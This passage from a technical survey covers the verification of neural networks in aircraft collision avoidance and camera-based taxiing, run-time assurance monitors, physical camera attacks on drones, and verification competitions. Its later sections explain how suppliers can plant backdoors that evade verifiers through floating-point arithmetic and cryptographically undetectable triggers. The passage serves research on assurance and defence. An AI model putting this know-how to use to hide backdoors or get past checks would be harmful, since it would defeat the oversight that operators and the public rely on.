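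### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the closed-loop property that the aircraft never have a near mid-air collision. They assumed favourable conditions, in which the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. The real system would face worse conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

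Their method starts from collisions, defined as states with less than 500 feet of horizontal distance and no vertical separation. They divide these states into about 1.27 million cells, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft had been at the same altitude all along. For each cell, they run the aircraft's motion backwards by one second to find every state that could have led there. They round those states to a grid, run the network on each grid point, and discard the points where it would not have issued the advisory in question. Then they go back another second from the states that remain.

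If no states remain, the collisions in that cell cannot happen. If the search gets back to a state in which the aircraft are farther apart than the system's range of 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), it has found a complete flight that ends in a collision.

Rounding makes this practical because it replaces infinitely many inputs with a finite number, so Bak and Tran only have to run the networks, not analyse what happens inside them. However, a proof holds only for a system that rounds its inputs in the same way before they reach the network. Any collision they find can be replayed on the original system without rounding. If the replay is safe, Bak and Tran make the grid finer and search again.

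The attempted proof failed almost at once. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually took less than a minute to find a flight in which the original networks caused or failed to prevent a collision. The paper describes four such flights in detail:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ownship is too slow to get away |
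| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship is already clear of the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into the path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The system keeps advising right turns in the last seconds, when stopping the turn would probably have avoided the collision |
| 111 | 390 | After more than two minutes, the advice flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision |

In the last case, the flip happens just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, where the angle that represents the intruder's direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

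Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so they tried again with the ownship restricted to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof succeeded after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. It covers the system with inputs rounded to a grid of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The proof failed again for ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the third flight in the table is the counterexample.

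These results do not show that replacing the table made the system less safe, because Bak and Tran did not replay the flights with the table. The table might fail in some of them too. The fault in the first flight may be the system's range, and a table with the same range would have the same fault.

Random simulation rarely finds such flights. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters, an average of about 17 in 1.5 million ended in a collision if the aircraft started at the same altitude, and 0.07 if they started at different altitudes. In all the simulated collisions at the same altitude, the intruder was flying at more than 920 feet per second, so none of the 150 million simulations produced anything like the fourth flight.

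Such rare cases hardly affect an estimate of the accident rate, but they matter much more if someone wants to cause a collision. An attacker who flies the intruder controls its speed and heading, which are inputs to the network, and needs only one combination that works. Some of this danger does not come from neural networks, because, as Bak and Tran point out, no advice can reliably protect the ownship from a faster intruder that manoeuvres to hit it.

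### Proving safety for an unlimited time

One way to prove a closed-loop property is to calculate all the states the aircraft could reach after one second, then after two, and so on. The calculation has to approximate, and the errors build up with each step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, explains that tools that use this method can therefore guarantee safety only for a limited time. It points to the work of Teuber and his co-authors as a way around the problem.

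Their method starts with a proof, like the one for ACAS X, that a controller is safe forever if it always chooses from a set of permitted actions. From this proof they derive a condition on the network alone: its output must be a permitted action in every state the proof covers. This is a single-output property, so a network verifier can check it once the formulas are in a suitable form. If the property holds, the proof's safety guarantee applies to the network. In their example of a car following another, the network may choose any acceleration that doesn't make a crash unavoidable.

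Single-output properties can establish safety if someone derives them from a proof about the whole system. The ten ACAS Xu properties don't, because they came from a list of sensible expectations instead.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks that give vertical advice, using the safe region from Jeannin and colleagues. Each of the eight networks has 270 units, and the previous advisory determines which one runs. They assumed that the intruder stays level and left out "clear of conflict" advisories, as the earlier proofs had. The two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one case the system advises the pilot to climb and then to descend, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. When the intruder could also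 climb or descend, Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

The method found faults in the networks, and these faults bear on whether learned components reopen attack surface that a proof had closed. The theorem for vertical advice assumes that every new advisory passes the test L, but six of the networks sometimes issue one that fails it. If such a network replaced a table that always passed, the assumption would no longer hold, and collisions that the proof had excluded would become possible again. For horizontal advice, the theorem never covered the table, so replacing it would not remove such a guarantee.

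Researchers have proved controllers of this kind safe under narrower conditions. Bak and Tran describe an earlier proof that took 227 hours of processor time for a simplified horizontal system in which both aircraft had fixed speeds. With the same fixed speeds and rounded inputs, their own method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute. Faster methods are still appearing. *Closing the Loop* (2026) aims to analyse the network and the physics in a single framework, because existing tools either handle them separately or scale badly to larger networks.

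### Keeping the table's decisions

Designers can also rely less on the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid that stores the table's entry wherever the network disagrees with the table. The system uses the stored entry for the current situation if there is one, and otherwise uses the network. The table serves as the specification, and checking the hybrid against every entry proves that it makes the same decisions. The hybrid therefore also reproduces any unsafe advice in the table.

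The network may be unnecessary for some purposes. Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables exactly, using binary decision diagrams, a data structure that stores repeated patterns of decisions only once. The five tables shrank from 944 megabytes each to between 1.8 and 2.8, which is larger than the networks but well within the size limit that motivated them. On average, the diagrams also ran faster than the networks. However, the diagrams store only the best advisory, and ACAS Xu needs the scores of all five advisories to deal with several intruders at once. For now, the networks keep the advantage of providing those scores.

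### Why verification worked here

All these results depend on features that many learned components lack. The first is a small number of inputs. If we divide each input into ten steps, five inputs give 100,000 combinations, which a computer can try in moments, but 100 inputs give 10¹⁰⁰. A controller that reads camera images has far more than 100 inputs. Reluplex also benefits from the networks' small size, although it doesn't try every combination.

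The second is that the physics is known. A few equations describe how an aircraft turns, and Bak and Tran use them to trace a flight backwards exactly. The environment model E fits on a page, and the network's next input follows from the new positions of the aircraft. No comparable equation predicts the next email a language-model agent will read.

The third is that someone can write down what the system must never do. The rule "never within 500 feet at the same altitude" fits on one line. ACAS Xu therefore had a specification, and the computing time proved manageable. Of the three obstacles to verifying learned components, the only one left was a property that was false for the networks as trained.

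## TaxiNet: steering an aircraft from camera images

A network that processes camera images is harder to verify than the ACAS Xu networks, because nobody can write down which images it must interpret correctly. Much of the research on this problem uses TaxiNet, an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway or runway. Boeing developed it for Assured Autonomy, a DARPA programme on the safety of autonomous systems with learned components.

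A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead. From each picture, a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A handwritten controller converts these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's network takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a much smaller network on greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, partly so that a network verifier could check it quickly.

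### Which images count?

Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) wrote this as □(CTE ≤ 1.5), where CTE is the distance from the centreline and the box means "at all times". The requirement for the network is that, for every image of the taxiway from offset p and heading θ, its estimates should be close to p and θ. This is harder to formalise because "image of the taxiway", unlike the other terms, has no mathematical definition.

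There are about 10³⁰⁸ possible 128-pixel images with 256 shades per pixel, and almost all of them are noise. A formula would have to pick out the ones that a camera could record from a given position, whatever the weather, shadows and tyre marks. Describing the scene by its parts doesn't help. Salay and Czarnecki point out that defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head replaces one undefined term with four. Similarly, if a taxiway is defined as a centreline between two edge lines, someone still has to specify which patterns of pixels count as a line.

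One approach is to seek a proof that covers all possible pixel values. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) reports that this always produces counterexamples, such as images without texture, which experts reject as too unlike what a camera records in practice. Another approach allows only small changes to existing photographs. This condition is precise and covers pixel noise, but it leaves out changes in lighting or a new skid mark.

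In the notation E, M ⊨ P, the property P and the network inside M are available, but the part of E that relates the aircraft's position to the camera image is missing. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) conclude in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that reasoning about the images possible in the real world is "not a precise mathematical statement".

### Failures with and without an adversary

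Researchers can still test the whole system without a specification for the images. Fremont and his co-authors simulated more than 4,000 runs of Boeing's system at different times of day and in different weather. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had to get within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds, then stay there until the 30-second run ended. It succeeded in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

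Replacing the network's estimates with the true position and heading turned every failing case that had been found into a success, so the network was at fault. It performed badly in the dim light of early morning and at an intersection where another runway interrupted the markings. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow disrupted the network's estimates, and turning off shadows in the simulator removed the fluctuations. Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 83% and cut runway departures to 0.6%, but the intersection still caused failures.

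Unlike those runs, the tests by Julian and colleagues deliberately searched for image disturbances that would make the system fail. In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft steered by their small network had ended no more than about a metre from the centreline. They then allowed every pixel to change slightly, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With changes of up to 0.028, they found a sequence of 26 disturbed images, one per second, that took the aircraft off the taxiway. With changes of up to 0.04, 11 images were enough. The search found no failure at 0.027, but this does not prove that none exists.

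These disturbances altered the reduced image inside the system. An attacker standing beside the taxiway would have to produce a similar effect with real objects or light, which is harder.

### A generated image in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) dealt with the missing specification by training a second network to imitate the camera. (Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex, is a different researcher.) They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks together. One generates images, and the other learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the generator to improve.

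Katz and her co-authors trained their generator on 10,000 simulated images of a 200-metre stretch of runway. Its inputs are the aircraft's offset and heading, plus two numbers that account for other variation, such as where the dashes of the centreline fall. They connected its output to the input of the small network that Julian and his co-authors had trained. The combined network takes four numbers and produces the estimates that determine the steering angle, so a verifier can handle it in much the same way as ACAS Xu. Using the generator replaces the vague condition "every image of the runway" with "every image this generator can produce".

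The proof divides the possible offsets and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculates the smallest and largest possible steering angles, whatever values the two extra inputs take. The equations of motion then give the cells that the aircraft could occupy next. Repeating this step shows which cells it could ever reach. If the aircraft starts within 10 metres of the centreline, with its heading off by less than 10 degrees, it arrives in a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and never leaves. The analysis is inconclusive for some starting positions near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

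The proof assumes that the camera never records an image the generator couldn't produce. Katz and colleagues tested this by measuring the distance from each training image to the closest generated one. A distance of 1 is equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits. Which images the proof covers therefore depends partly on where the generator works well.

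This closeness offers little protection against an attacker. Changing each of 128 pixels by 0.028 gives a distance of only about 0.32 (√128 × 0.028), and disturbances of that size had already steered an aircraft using the same network off the taxiway. The two results are compatible because the generator may be unable to produce the disturbed images.

Later work has improved both the calculation of reachable states and the GAN that imitates the camera. For the same taxiing system, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than that of Cai and colleagues, so their method can prove safety in cases where the older one fails. The combined network is still a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026)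 replaced the GAN with a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting. With 50,000 adjustable numbers, the new generator reproduced unseen taxiing images more accurately than a GAN with 2.76 million.

They ran their full verification method on a different system, a car that must brake before an obstacle. Using an existing GAN, they proved 6,536 of the problem's 10,000 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. The previous method had left 38% of the cells undecided.

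A proof can cover a stated range of lighting. The method lets the lighting change at every step, so the proof includes the worst sequence within that range, and an attacker who can only dim or brighten the scene within those limits gains nothing. The proof does not cover other changes to the scene, such as an extra line painted on the tarmac. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have only measured how closely the generator matches simulated images, and have no formal guarantee connecting it to a camera.

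An attacker who chooses the scene can therefore make the assumption false. By the test set out earlier, this again allows what the proof had ruled out. But the weakness was there from the start, because the generator only approximated the camera.

### A measured error rate in place of the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, left out the images altogether. They ran Boeing's 24-layer network on 11,108 images and counted how often it confused one position or heading with another. They then replaced the camera and network with a random component that makes the same errors at the same rates. These are the rates for heading, divided into three categories:

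| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers five categories of offset. The tables, a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion together form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate the chance that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

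An aircraft that starts on the centreline and heading straight should keep going straight. Given the error rates for offset and heading and the controller's rules, it has a 61% chance of doing so, a 27% chance of turning right by mistake, and a 12% chance of turning left. After a right turn, it has about a 4% chance of turning right again, which counts in the model as turning too far. The chance of this failure in the first two steps is therefore about 27% × 4%, or 1%. The model is very coarse, so this figure illustrates the method but is not a reliable estimate for a real aircraft.

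The calculation is exact, and it is quick because its size doesn't depend on the size of the network. But the resulting probability is for the Markov chain, which represents TaxiNet only if the error rates are right. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images. The intervals are valid only if the images are a representative sample and conditions don't change.

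TaxiNet's error rate depends heavily on lighting, so a single table of error rates can't describe both bright and dark scenes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) compares the network's errors in each. With the aircraft centred and heading straight, the network classified 964 bright images correctly and placed 44 in one of the wrong heading categories. In the dark, it classified 499 correctly and placed 621 in that same wrong category.

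The 2.1% in the table is a frequency over ordinary pictures, but an attacker would try to arrange a scene that falls within that 2.1%. The calculated probability assumes representative images, so it would no longer bound the risk.

Păsăreanu and her co-authors also added a check on the network's internal values, using patterns that had accompanied large errors in other test images. About 82% of the images passed, and accuracy on those images rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for offset. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after ten consecutive failures it enters a safe state. They modeled these attempts as independent, which makes ten failures in a row extremely unlikely, but in practice a shadow or a deliberately placed object would still be there in the next image.

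### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the system while it operates, and a simpler mechanism takes over when safety is at risk, so no proof about the network is needed. The approach builds on the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. Simplex combines an unverified high-performance controller with a simple verified controller and a verified switch between them.

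The switch has to act early, because a moving vehicle can't stop instantly. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The switch must hand over control before the system leaves R. If engineers can prove that it always does, the unverified controller can't cause an unsafe state, however it behaves.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a run-time assurance architecture for Boeing's taxiing system. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. One uses GPS, one finds the line in the camera image with conventional image processing, and one adds up measured accelerations. A selector chooses the most reliable estimate, and a contingency manager uses it to choose the fallback speed command: continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance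 and avoids unnecessary stops on the runway by giving the network time to recover.

The developers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct. They tested the design with deliberately badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and run at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, describes the fault as a simulated defect, so the demonstration does not show how the design would perform against an attacker.

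The proofs don't require a definition of a taxiway image, but they assume that at least one monitor gives a good enough position and that the selector chooses it. This assumption can hold against an attacker who controls only the scene, because changing the view does not alter GPS signals or measured accelerations. But the monitors are not fully independent. The camera-based estimate can reset the GPS position, and the acceleration monitor starts from an estimate supplied by one of the other two. A misleading scene that also causes errors in the conventional image processing could therefore affect all three monitors. Falsified GPS signals would be a separate problem.

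Cofer raises the more general question of whether engineers can build monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, because other sensors measure position, but a monitor for pedestrian detection would have to recognise pedestrians itself. The fallback also has to be safe. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, but one on the ground usually can, although an attacker could block a runway by repeatedly triggering the monitor.

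### Physical attacks on cameras

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested drones that follow a person at a fixed distance. An umbrella with a printed pattern made the drones come much closer than they should. When the researchers knew the tracking network's internals, the attack succeeded in every physical test. It also worked on three commercial drones whose internals they had not studied, causing the drones to be captured or to crash. *CHAI* (2025) reports that printed signs misled models that interpret both images and text in drones and vehicles, with success rates of up to 93%. One affected task was choosing where a drone should make an emergency landing.

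The drone results matter for TaxiNet because each movement of the drone changed the next picture, yet later pictures did not correct the error the attack caused. Xie and colleagues also found that the pattern could evade defences that look for inconsistencies between successive images. This is a reason to prefer monitors that use a different sensor over ones that examine the same camera's output.

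Testing components individually can also exaggerate the danger. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that hid objects from a detector more than 70% of the time could have no effect on the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were included. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but overall success rates were much lower than expected. A likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so hiding it briefly has little effect.

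There is less evidence about systems in military use. DARPA's programme page *SABER* states that researchers have not demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The programme aims to build a red team that can attack autonomous ground and air vehicles under realistic conditions. According to AFCEA, a defence technology association, it starts with four months of planning, followed by nine months with four exercises and repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract for the work. These announcements describe planned tests and give no results.

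## Neural networks built to pass a check and then misbehave

The developers of the aircraft networks wanted them to be safe. A company that buys a network can't assume the same of its supplier, and a developer who trains a model on text from the internet can't assume that everyone who wrote the text meant well. One protection is to ask for a certificate, meaning a network verifier's finding that the network has a required property. An attacker who can choose the inputs will look for one for which the certificate is wrong. An attacker who supplies the network can also design it to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

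### What network verifiers can handle

Developers of network verifiers compare their tools each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the alleged counterexample through the network to check whether it violates the property. But if every tool misses the counterexample, a false proof can go unnoticed. One benchmark (a set of related tasks) therefore contains only false properties whose counterexamples are deliberately hard to find, so a claimed proof points to a bug in the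 verifier.

In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones, from fields such as collision avoidance, image recognition, power grids and malware detection. α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN works through a network layer by layer, calculating lower and upper limits for each unit's output. If the final limits are too loose to settle the question, it divides the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation.

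*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that 13 tools took part the following year, on 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular tasks, and the organisers marked one of its answers as wrong. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Vibecheck had no answers marked as wrong, while NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

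The largest network in both years was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Language models are much larger. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained one with 13 billion parameters, about 94 times as many, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this model is still much smaller than the leading ones.

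The gap is wider for transformers, the type of network that most language models use. The competition's main transformer benchmark has two image classifiers, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The 13-billion-parameter model is about 170,000 times as large as the larger classifier. Another benchmark includes larger networks with transformer layers, but they take only five inputs.

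The networks in one benchmark classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units then classifies it from 30 numbers. The proof covers only this small network, so it doesn't show that every rewording of a question produces numbers within the verified range.

Verification can be difficult for reasons other than network size. The 2026 competition includes image classifiers whose developers trained them specifically to make robustness easier to prove. α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions about these classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question.

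### Computer arithmetic

A network's mathematical description uses real numbers, but computers usually run the network with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so it can represent 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2 but not 2²⁴ + 1. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 2²⁴. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, the result is 1. Changing the order to 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in single precision too.

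Rounding errors in a network are usually tiny, but they can change its answer when two classes have almost the same score. The VNN-COMP organisers ran into this in 2025, with no attacker involved, when some counterexamples gave different outputs on different hardware and no longer violated the property. When the organisers also accepted counterexamples that fell short of violating the property by up to a millionth, the number of wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 for the tool CORA and from 5 to 17 for the tool NeuralSAT.

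In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment and required its input to meet the specification exactly. If the output missed the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but the organisers did not count the result against tools that claimed a proof. These rules make the scoring reproducible, but the organisers acknowledge that their reference calculation also involves rounding, so it can't settle borderline cases for every computer.

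Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already shown that an attacker could exploit such errors. They used MIPVerify, a verifier designed either to prove a property or to find a counterexample, and five standard ways of running a network on CPUs and GPUs. They adjusted the brightness of 64 images until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter the network's answer, then searched for a small change that did. They found one in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and method, so MIPVerify's claim was false in those cases. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

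CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, uses looser limits and did not certify any of the borderline images on which Jia and Rinard tried it. But they fooled CROWN with all five methods when they designed the network as well as the input. Their scenario was a company that accepts a network from an untrusted source if a verifier certifies it. Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a safety margin, by verifying slightly larger changes than necessary, guarantees nothing, because a malicious supplier may be able to design the network to magnify the rounding errors.

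### A sound proof about the wrong network

Some verifiers allow for rounding by rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up, so the exact result always lies between the two. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough. A verifier is theoretically sound if whatever it proves is true of the ideal network, which calculates with real numbers, and practically sound if whatever it proves is true of the network that actually runs. They showed that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

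For example, the exact sum of 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ is 2. A verifier that adds them in this order in single precision gets 2, then 2²⁴ + 2, then 2 again. Nothing needs rounding, so its lower and upper limits are both 2. If the deployed program instead starts with 2²⁴ and then adds the two 1s, each 1 is lost to rounding. After subtracting 2²⁴, the program gets 0, which is outside the verifier's limits.

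A GPU splits long sums among many processors. The order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many images the GPU processes at once, and may even change between runs. To be practically sound, a verifier has to cover every order that might occur. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the largest or smallest result is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems discussed earlier.

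An attacker can use this to build a backdoor that is triggered by the computer the network runs on, regardless of the input. Szász and colleagues added such backdoors to a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier normally labelled 98.11% of test images correctly, but only 0.11% when the backdoor was active. One version misbehaved when a GPU processed images one at a time but worked normally when the GPU processed ten together.

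They then ran eight verifiers on networks with four such backdoors. One of the verifiers was β-CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN is built.

| What activates the backdoor | Verifiers that noticed it | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Different numerical precision | None | All eight |
| Different order of addition, easiest version | All eight | None |
| Different order of addition, harder version | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
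| Different order of addition, hardest version | None | All eight |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes with the harder version to luck, since nothing in those verifiers guarantees them. The hardest version is less of a practical threat, because its backdoor stayed inactive in all eight computing environments they tried. The precision backdoor is more worrying, because every verifier missed it and it needs only a common mismatch between the verifier's settings and the deployed network's.

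This kind of backdoor affects any system proof that relies on a network verifier. Teuber and colleagues, for example, extend a safety theorem to an aircraft's neural network once a verifier has shown that all its outputs are permitted. If a supplier used such a backdoor to get past the verifier, the aircraft could do what the theorem had excluded, because the safety proof assumes that the deployed network behaves like the ideal one.

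Fixed-point arithmetic avoids part of the problem. It stores each number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 0.001. Adding such numbers is like adding integers, so the order makes no difference as long as the sums stay within the range the computer can store. Multiplication still rounds, but the error has a fixed limit that the verifier can account for. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to achieve practical soundness. Jia and Rinard had suggested a similar idea, networks restricted to coarse values, but noted that there was much less research on training and verifying them.

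Another option is to fix the hardware, the software and the order of every calculation, and have the verifier follow the same steps. The extension of the seL4 proofs to compiled code is similar, since it covers the program a particular processor runs. The VNN-COMP organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. That would catch bugs in a verifier, but a correct proof about the ideal network could still fail to hold for the deployed one.

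### Backdoors that an audit cannot find

A supplier can also put a backdoor in the ideal network, so exact arithmetic would not remove it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that buyers cannot always detect such a backdoor if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

In their example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on held-out data and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it make any application succeed with a slight change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants.

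In the formal definition, an honest training procedure produces a classifier h, while a dishonest one produces a classifier h̃ and a key. Anyone with the key can change an input x slightly, to x′, so that h̃(x′) differs from h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish h̃ from h noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient, in the usual cryptographic sense, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

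**Black-box undetectability** concerns a tester who can submit inputs and see the outputs but can't look inside the model. The theorem covers every classifier, assuming that there are one-way functions, functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers can use them to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer only if it finds one. Without the key, finding an input on which it differs from the original classifier would mean forging a signature. A tester who could read the code might still notice the check.

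**White-box undetectability** is much stronger, because it holds even when the tester also has the weights and training data. Goldwasser and her co-authors proved it for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. The first, called random Fourier features, has hidden units that compute cosines using fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The second uses ReLU units with random weights. The supplier can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Detecting the backdoor in the cosine network would require solving the lattice problems that underlie much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In the ReLU network, it would require solving sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in random data that involves only a few of the variables.

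Anyone who sees one input that triggers a white-box backdoor can make others, whereas seeing signed inputs for the signature backdoor doesn't help anyone forge a new one. It is also unknown whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training. The signature backdoor can, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but the standard training method leaves it unchanged. The white-box theorem doesn't cover deep networks trained in the usual way, so it doesn't show that inspecting a language model's weights is futile.

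The black-box theorem implies that no practical amount of input-output testing can rule out a backdoor in a model from an untrusted supplier. The white-box theorem implies that for some networks, even the weights and training data are not enough to rule one out. An audit of the training itself must include the random numbers, which the buyer could supply. But proving that the training was correct takes the supplier considerably more computing than the training does, and the proof helps much less if the buyer relies on the supplier to design the training procedure.

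The white-box version also limits what verifiers can achieve. Suppose an honest procedure produced classifiers with no adversarial inputs, and an efficient, sound verifier could prove this. Because the verifier is sound, it could not prove the same of the backdoored classifiers, in which every input has an adversarial input nearby. Anyone could then use the verifier to tell the two apart, which is impossible if the backdoor is undetectable. So any efficient, sound verifier must also fail to certify the honest classifiers, even though they have no adversarial inputs.

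If a verifier proves a property over a stated range of inputs, as Katz and colleagues did for several ACAS Xu properties, no secret key can produce a violation in that range, provided the deployed arithmetic matches the arithmetic used in the proof. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem, because the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs. For image classifiers, verifiers usually prove only that small changes to particular pictures don't alter the answer, so a backdoor could still work on every other picture.

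### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Someone who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser et al. (2022) analysed one method, which adds random noise to an input many times and averages the classifier's answers. This method works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. A supplier who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

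*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors without detecting them, and compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts on a ten-hour clock numbered 0 to 9, so that 7 + 5 should give 2. The program is wrong for a random 15% of inputs. To find 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 8. The program calculates 7 + 8, which gives 5, and 5 − 8, which gives 7. Adding these results gives 2, the correct answer.

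Each of the three steps has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. A much larger clock gives the user many random numbers to choose from, so they can repeat the calculation and take the most common answer, which is very unlikely to be wrong.

The same idea can work against a backdoor because the user gives the model random inputs in place of the suspicious one. These inputs individually look ordinary, and a backdoored model has to answer most of them correctly to appear accurate.

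The method needs a known relationship between the right answers to different inputs. The proofs therefore assume that the right answers roughly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class of fairly simple yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the model. No such formula is known for whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, so the method doesn't yet apply to networks that make such judgments. Removing the backdoor must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the buyer could train a new one instead. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that related techniques could eventually protect real systems.

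### Backdoors planted through training data

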